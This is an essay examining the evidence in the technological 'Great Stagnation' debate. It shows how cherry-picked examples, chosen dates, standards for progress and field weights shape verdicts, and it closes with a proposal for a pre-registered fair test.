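Several American writers offered biotechnology as an answer to stagnation in late 2020, around the time the first Covid-19 vaccine results came out. In the Progressive Policy Institute's *Cracks in the Great Stagnation* (2020), Caleb Watney called the vaccines the most obvious sign that innovation was returning to the physical world. Khan (2020), in *The age of genetic engineering begins*, answered Thiel and Cowen by name, citing cheap DNA sequencing and CRISPR. The economist Noah Smith included CRISPR and mRNA vaccines among his reasons for optimism in Noahpinion's *Techno-optimism for the 2020s*. In The Week's *Is the great stagnation over?*, James Pethokoukis put more weight on an AI program that could predict the shapes of proteins.

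Cowen's agreement counted for more because his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* had given the idea its usual name. In a Marginal Revolution post, *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020), he listed about a dozen advances, including mRNA vaccines and a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. He concluded that stagnation was "almost certainly" over in the biomedical sciences, though less obviously elsewhere. He made a similar case in a TED interview, *The end of our 50-year stagnation* (2021), and in *The Biomedical Revolution Needs a Few Economists* (2023) he called the present "a golden age for biomedicine".

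Most of these writers were not saying that Thiel had been wrong, since saying that stagnation is ending implies that it happened. Cowen had predicted in 2011 that it would end within twenty years. Even Thiel took this view for a while. Noahpinion's *Techno-optimism roundup* quotes him calling the pandemic a "giant watershed moment" and 2020 the first year of the 21st century. So people use CRISPR and the mRNA vaccines to argue either that the thesis was always false or that it was true until recently. The second argument is compatible with most of what Thiel wrote in 2011.

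The main reply came from an anonymous blogger at Applied Divinity Studies, whom Smith quotes at length in Noahpinion's *Answering the Techno-Pessimists (complete)*. The blogger asked what had changed since the optimists found the stagnation thesis convincing. They cited cheap solar power, but the price of solar had been falling for years while they still accepted the thesis, from $1.68 to $0.88 a watt by 2012. If cheaper solar panels were evidence against stagnation in 2020, the same was true in 2012.

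Smith answered that solar supplied only about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2019, too little to affect national productivity. This explains the productivity figures well, but it doesn't explain why so many people changed their minds within a few weeks. In the roundup, Smith says he is "pretty sure" that the vaccine got them all thinking this way. Solar panels and batteries had already been improving for years, and the vaccine's vivid success apparently led people to notice.

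### Three fields out of twenty

A small calculation shows how much the method of choosing examples matters. Suppose technology consists of 20 equally important fields, of which either 4 or 10 have stalled. Someone who doesn't know which number is right hears about 3 fields, all stalled.

There are 1,140 ways to choose three fields from 20. If 4 of the 20 have stalled, only 4 of those choices consist entirely of stalled fields, so the chance of drawing three stalled fields at random is 0.35 percent. If 10 have stalled, 120 choices do, and the chance is 10.5 percent, 30 times as high. A listener who thought the two cases equally likely, and then saw three stalled fields drawn at random, should be about 97 percent sure that 10 have stalled.

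But if an advocate picked the three fields because they had stalled, the listener should still think the two worlds equally likely, because the advocate could have found three stalled fields in either. The same is true if a critic picks three fields because they are advancing, since each world contains at least ten of those.

Even a suspicion of cherry-picking removes most of the examples' value as evidence. If the listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the advocate picked the fields, the odds in favor of the second world drop from 30:1 to about 1.1:1, and the listener's confidence in it falls from 97 percent to 52 percent.

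A longer list of examples is stronger evidence, because an advocate who names five stalled fields has shown that at least five have stalled, however carefully he chose them. But either side can lengthen its list by splitting one field into several. Concorde and flying cars are both examples from travel, and a critic who lists DNA sequencing, CRISPR and a CRISPR treatment as three advances counts some of the same progress more than once.

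If Thiel cherry-picked his examples, they don't support his conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Critics who accuse him of cherry-picking also tend to rely on examples of their own. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* rejects his comparisons with the decline of Rome and Ming China, then offers a single case that turned out well, the American Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, as proof that a troubled period can lead to renewal.

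### Start and end dates

Thiel starts his slow period in about 1970, at the end of the fastest half-century of productivity growth in the American record, so almost any period that followed would look slow. Robert Gordon's figures for total factor productivity can support several conclusions, depending on which periods one compares.

| Earlier period | Later period | Growth per year | Apparent result |
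|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 2004–2014 | 1.9% to 0.4% | Fell by nearly four-fifths |
| 1920–1970 | 1994–2004 | 1.9% to 1.0% | Fell by nearly half |
| 1890–1920 | 1970–1994 | About 0.5% to 0.6% | Hardly changed |
| 1890–1920 | 1994–2004 | About 0.5% to 1.0% | Doubled |

AEI's *Unhappy 50th anniversary of the Great Stagnation, but there's hope* describes productivity growth as weak since the post-war boom, except between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. That is accurate, but a writer who sets aside the best decade as an exception should let an opponent set aside the worst, the 1970s, when oil prices soared.

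The choice of end date can mislead as easily. A chart of American life expectancy that starts in 2000 shows a slight decline if it stops in 2021, during the pandemic, but a gain of about two years if it continues to 2024.

Optimists have also made mistaken forecasts. In December 2020 Cowen thought it "entirely possible" that total factor productivity would grow by 5 percent or more in 2021, and expected very high growth for two more years. It grew by about 3 percent in 2021, as businesses reopened, and fell in 2022. Cowen had warned that such a jump would not prove a lasting recovery. Someone judging by single years could have announced the end of stagnation in 2021 and its return in 2022.

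### Cure or improvement

Engadget argued that advances in detecting Alzheimer's still count, even without a cure. Thiel seems to have had a stricter standard in mind. He is entitled to one, but he would have to apply it to the earlier period as well.

A standard that counts only cures would exclude some of the greatest successes of the years before 1970. Insulin, which doctors first gave to a patient in 1922, kept people with diabetes alive without curing them, and the polio vaccine prevented the disease but didn't cure it. The later period also has some cures. Since 2013 doctors have been able to cure more than nine in ten people with hepatitis C, a virus that can destroy the liver, with a few months of pills. Antibiotics now cure most stomach ulcers, which doctors used to blame on stress. Thiel's critics could strengthen their case by citing hepatitis C more often, because the treatment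 has reached millions of people and CRISPR treatments have not.

A standard that counts any improvement is too easy to meet, because nearly every field improves a little. By that standard, medicine has advanced against Alzheimer's, heart disease and cancer, and air travel has advanced too. The standard has to measure how much each field improved in both periods.

The verdict also depends on whether a new technology replaces an older one. The economist Dietrich Vollrath noted in Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* that many current innovations aim to replace what we already have rather than add to it. A solar farm that replaces a coal plant gives households the same electricity with less pollution, whereas a town's first power station gave households electricity they had never had. Counting the two as equal exaggerates recent progress, at least for anyone who cares little about pollution.

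Counting only dramatic breakthroughs would miss most growth. Smith cites an estimate by Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow that about three-quarters of productivity growth comes from improvements to existing products. Both sides rely on breakthroughs, or the lack of them, because pointing out smaller improvements, such as dishwashers that use less water, attracts little attention.

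### Discovery or use

In 1485 Leonardo da Vinci drew a flying machine with flapping wings, which had almost no effect on people's lives. The heavy plough, a much duller invention, fed large numbers of people in medieval northern Europe. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, use these two examples to argue that an invention's importance depends on how people use it, but this doesn't settle which year should be credited with the invention.

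| Technology | Discovery or first proposal | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1928 | Mid-1940s |
| Measles vaccine | 1963 in the United States | 1970s onwards in poor countries |
| Oral rehydration for diarrhoea | 1960s | 1970s and 1980s |
| mRNA vaccines | 1988 | 2020–2021 |

The 1988 date for mRNA vaccines comes from the Institute for Progress's *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?* The measles vaccine and oral rehydration, a drink of sugar, salt and water that has saved tens of millions of children, were discovered before 1970, in Thiel's age of progress. If they are dated by use instead, they fall after 1970, in his age of stagnation.

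Thiel usually dates inventions by their discovery. In The Harvard Salient, for example, he credited penicillin to the 1920s. Critics date the mRNA vaccines by their use in 2020. Either rule is acceptable if applied consistently, but someone who mixes them can assign inventions to whichever decade suits their argument.

Dating advances by their discovery also puts recent years at a disadvantage, because nobody yet knows which recent discoveries matter. A reader replying to Thiel's interview in The Harvard Salient gave an example from Alzheimer's research. Bruce Yankner of Harvard has suggested that a lack of lithium in the brain allows the disease to progress. Historians may date the breakthrough to the mid-2020s if he is right, but they will forget his suggestion otherwise.

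A delay in recognition can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose scientists make ten important discoveries every decade, and people recognise five of them immediately but take twenty years to recognise the other five. A historian who counts discoveries today will find ten in each of the older decades and only five in each of the last two.

### The weight of each field

Anyone who says that technology as a whole has slowed must decide how much each field counts. Thiel recognised the problem in his 2011 essay, asking who could properly weight progress in nanotechnology, cryptography, superstring theory and 610 other disciplines. He has never said what weights he uses, though by leaving out computing he in effect gives it a weight of zero.

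Crawford sorts technology into six fields: energy, manufacturing, agriculture, transportation, information and medicine. Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress* adopts his list. An example with invented rates, which roughly follow Thiel's picture of bits and atoms, shows how the weight given to each field can affect the verdict. In this example, all six fields improve by 3 percent a year before 1970. Afterwards, information improves by 15 percent a year and the other five by 1 percent.

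| Weight given to information | Average before 1970 | Average after 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as Thiel prefers | 3% | 1% |
| 5% | 3% | 1.7% |
| One-sixth, the same as the others | 3% | 3.3% |

The facts are the same in every row, but the verdict changes when the weight given to information passes about 14 percent. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about planes, reactors and computers and still disagree about whether technology had slowed.

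The choice of which people to count matters as much as the choice of fields. Cowen and Southwood conclude that whether progress has slowed probably depends on how one weighs progress per person against total progress. Many measures per person or per scientist show a slowdown in rich countries, but many totals do not. World output has recently grown by 3 to 4 percent a year, faster than in the nineteenth century. Thiel's thesis is about the most advanced countries, so growth in China and India doesn't refute it. But for most people alive, progress over the past fifty years has been the fastest in history.

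Different measures can point in opposite directions for the same year. Smith observes that the life expectancy of adult American men began rising much faster around 1970, just as productivity growth slowed. He thinks less smoking was probably a big part of the reason, so life expectancy, like productivity, isn't a clean measure of technology.

### Remembered successes and present efforts

People remember the past mainly by what worked, but they still see the failures of the present. They associate the medicine of the 1940s with penicillin, although in 1949 the Nobel committee also honoured the inventor of the lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the brains of psychiatric patients and left many of them permanently damaged. Suppose doctors try 1,000 ideas in each period and ten of them work. People remember the ten successes from the earlier period, but in the present they see mostly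 the other 990 ideas, including the Alzheimer's antibodies that failed.

The opposite bias is also common, because people who write about the present tend to count technologies that have not yet succeeded. Outside the Beltway's *A Golden Age for Medicine* quotes at length a 2023 New York Times Magazine article by David Wallace-Wells, who cited CRISPR, the Covid-19 vaccines, new obesity drugs and a small trial in which every patient's rectal cancer disappeared. Jennifer Doudna told him that she had never seen anything like the previous five years, and Barney Graham, who helped develop the mRNA vaccines, said that progress was in "an exponential phase". Both know the science far better than Thiel does, but they helped invent two of the technologies Wallace-Wells cited, and scientists whose methods failed would have been less optimistic.

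Watney's essay allows a rough check on this kind of optimism, because he published his list in November 2020 and said what failure would look like. He worried, for example, that virtual reality might stay "mostly a gaming console" and that meatless burgers might be a fad.

| Technology on Watney's list | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines | Over a billion people vaccinated against Covid-19, and a flu vaccine approved |
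| Driverless cars | More than half a million Waymo rides a week, but only in some cities |
| Virtual reality | Still used mainly for games |
| Plant-based meat | McDonald's dropped its McPlant burger in the United States after a trial |
| Nuclear fusion | No reactor supplies electricity to customers |

The Waymo figure comes from a November 2026 report in Fortune. One clear success, one partial success and three disappointments is a respectable record for a list of hopes. An optimist in 1955 might have listed jet airliners and the polio vaccine along with flying cars and electricity too cheap to meter. Comparing Watney's full list with only the jet airliners and polio vaccine would be unfair, as would comparing the full 1955 list with only the mRNA vaccines.

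### Whether Alzheimer's is a fair test

Thiel's defenders can say that he had a reason to choose Alzheimer's. About seven million Americans have it, and the government spends billions of dollars a year on research. If medicine can't make progress on such a common and well-funded disease, they might doubt that it can make progress on others.

This is a sensible rule for choosing a disease, but Alzheimer's isn't the only disease that fits it. Heart disease and cancer are also common and well funded, and death rates from both have fallen a great deal. So have deaths from AIDS, on which the American government has spent around $3 billion a year. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981 and had an effective combination of drugs by 1996. American deaths fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997, and people who start treatment early can now expect a nearly normal lifespan. Someone who applied Thiel's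 rule consistently would have to discuss all four diseases.

Choosing diseases that are common today also favours medicine's failures, since a disease often stays common because medicine has not beaten it. Polio was a fair test of medicine in 1950, but nobody proposes it now because the vaccine worked. Choosing diseases that were common at the start of the period would be fairer. But a list made in 1970 would probably have left out Alzheimer's, because most doctors then used the name for a rare dementia of middle age and blamed confusion in old people on ageing or hardened arteries. The neurologist Robert Katzman persuaded many of them otherwise with an editorial in 1976.

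The heavy funding for Alzheimer's also came mostly after 2011, so the disease was not well funded for most of Thiel's "40 to 50 years". The remaining defence of the example is that Alzheimer's is important and so should count heavily in any assessment of medicine. Weighted by deaths, it would count for about 4 percent in the United States in 2024, against 22 percent for heart disease. Including the years that patients and their families live with the disease would raise that share, but hardly enough for Alzheimer's to represent all of medicine.

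### Whether general tools should count for more

Critics of Thiel have a similar defence. They argue that a drug for one disease helps only people with that disease, while researchers can use CRISPR and mRNA against many diseases. Cowen made this argument in 2020, writing that many of the biomedical advances seemed connected to new platforms and should lead to further advances. If he is right, CRISPR and mRNA deserve more weight than their present uses suggest.

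Watney was more cautious and asked whether the new technologies were one-time gains from decades of investment or tools that would lead to further growth. Only their later uses can show which they are, so anyone who counts those uses in advance is relying on a forecast.

*What mRNA is Good For, And What It Maybe Isn't* (Lowe, 2021) gives a reason for caution about mRNA by separating vaccines from other treatments. Moderna at first mainly wanted to use mRNA to make patients' cells produce proteins as medicine, which is harder than making a vaccine. A vaccine needs only a little protein for a few days, because the immune system amplifies the effect, but a patient who lacks an enzyme needs the right amount of it, in the right organ, for life. All the products Moderna has brought to market so far are vaccines, so mRNA is a general tool for vaccines but not yet for medicine as a whole.

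CRISPR's value also depends on other inventions. Khan points out that it would have been much less useful in the 1980s, because scientists had not yet found most of the genes they would want to edit. For example, they didn't identify the gene for Huntington's disease until 1993. CRISPR and DNA sequencing therefore can't both get full credit for the same future gene treatments.

The earlier period had general tools too. In 1949 John Enders and his colleagues showed how to grow the polio virus in ordinary tissue in the laboratory. Within about twenty years, other scientists had used the technique to make vaccines against polio, measles, mumps and rubella. Another general tool is the randomised trial, which doctors have used since the late 1940s to test almost every kind of treatment. A critic who gives CRISPR extra weight for its generality should do the same for these tools.

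Economists also disagree about how much progress any one general tool explains. Steam power is the usual example, but Cowen and Southwood note that watchmaking and ship safety improved greatly during the Industrial Revolution without depending on coal. General tinkering may have mattered more than any single breakthrough. Even if the optimists are right about mRNA, proof could take decades. Cowen told Reason that the economic benefits of new vaccines in poor countries might not be evident for 40 to 50 years.

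### How to design a fair test

Making the choices before looking at the results would solve most of these problems. Medical researchers already register a trial's main outcome in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards. For medicine since 1970, the rules could look like this.

| Decision | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| List | The 20 diseases that killed the most Americans at the start of each period |
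| Measure | Percentage fall in the age-adjusted death rate, per decade |
| Periods | 1916–1970 and 1970–2024 |
| Weights | Each disease's share of deaths at the start of the period |
| Threshold | A slowdown means a fall at least a quarter slower than before |

The two periods are equally long, and neither begins or ends in a pandemic. Weighting by deaths is only one option, so the researchers should choose a second set of weights in advance, such as years of healthy life lost, and publish both results. If the results differ, the verdict depends on the weights.

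A fixed list will miss anything new. Smith makes this objection to studies of research productivity that follow one field for decades, since a field such as transistors did not exist before the 1940s. In the medical test, a list from 1970 would leave out AIDS. The researchers could add any disease that later enters the top 20, starting in the year it enters, and apply the same rule to the earlier period.

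They would also have to separate medicine from other causes of better health in both periods, because adjusting for those causes in only one period would determine the result. Less smoking improved health in the later period. Better housing and food improved it in the earlier one, when deaths from tuberculosis fell for decades before doctors had a drug for it.

For technology as a whole, Crawford's six fields would make a reasonable list. Each could be judged by a measure of what people get, such as the price of household electricity or the cost and safety of a journey. Ricón's survey of performance records came closer to this than anything Thiel or his critics have offered, though he was limited to the records available.

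The hardest problem is that everyone who might design the test already knows a lot about the results. A historian choosing fields knows, for example, that flight speed stopped rising and that the price of solar panels collapsed. One solution is to pick the fields at random from a list that somebody else compiled for another purpose, such as an official list of industries or diseases. The sample must still be large enough to be informative. In the example with 20 fields, a random draw of three contains exactly one stalled field 42 percent of the time if 4 have stalled and 39 percent of the time if 10 have, so that result barely helps to distinguish the two cases.

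Another solution is for supporters and critics of the thesis to design the test together. A supporter could propose the list of examples and a critic the weights, and each could object before anyone collects data. They could also agree now on measures for the next ten years, including the cancer death rate, the time it takes to build a reactor and the number of people treated with CRISPR, and write down what each would accept as a recovery.
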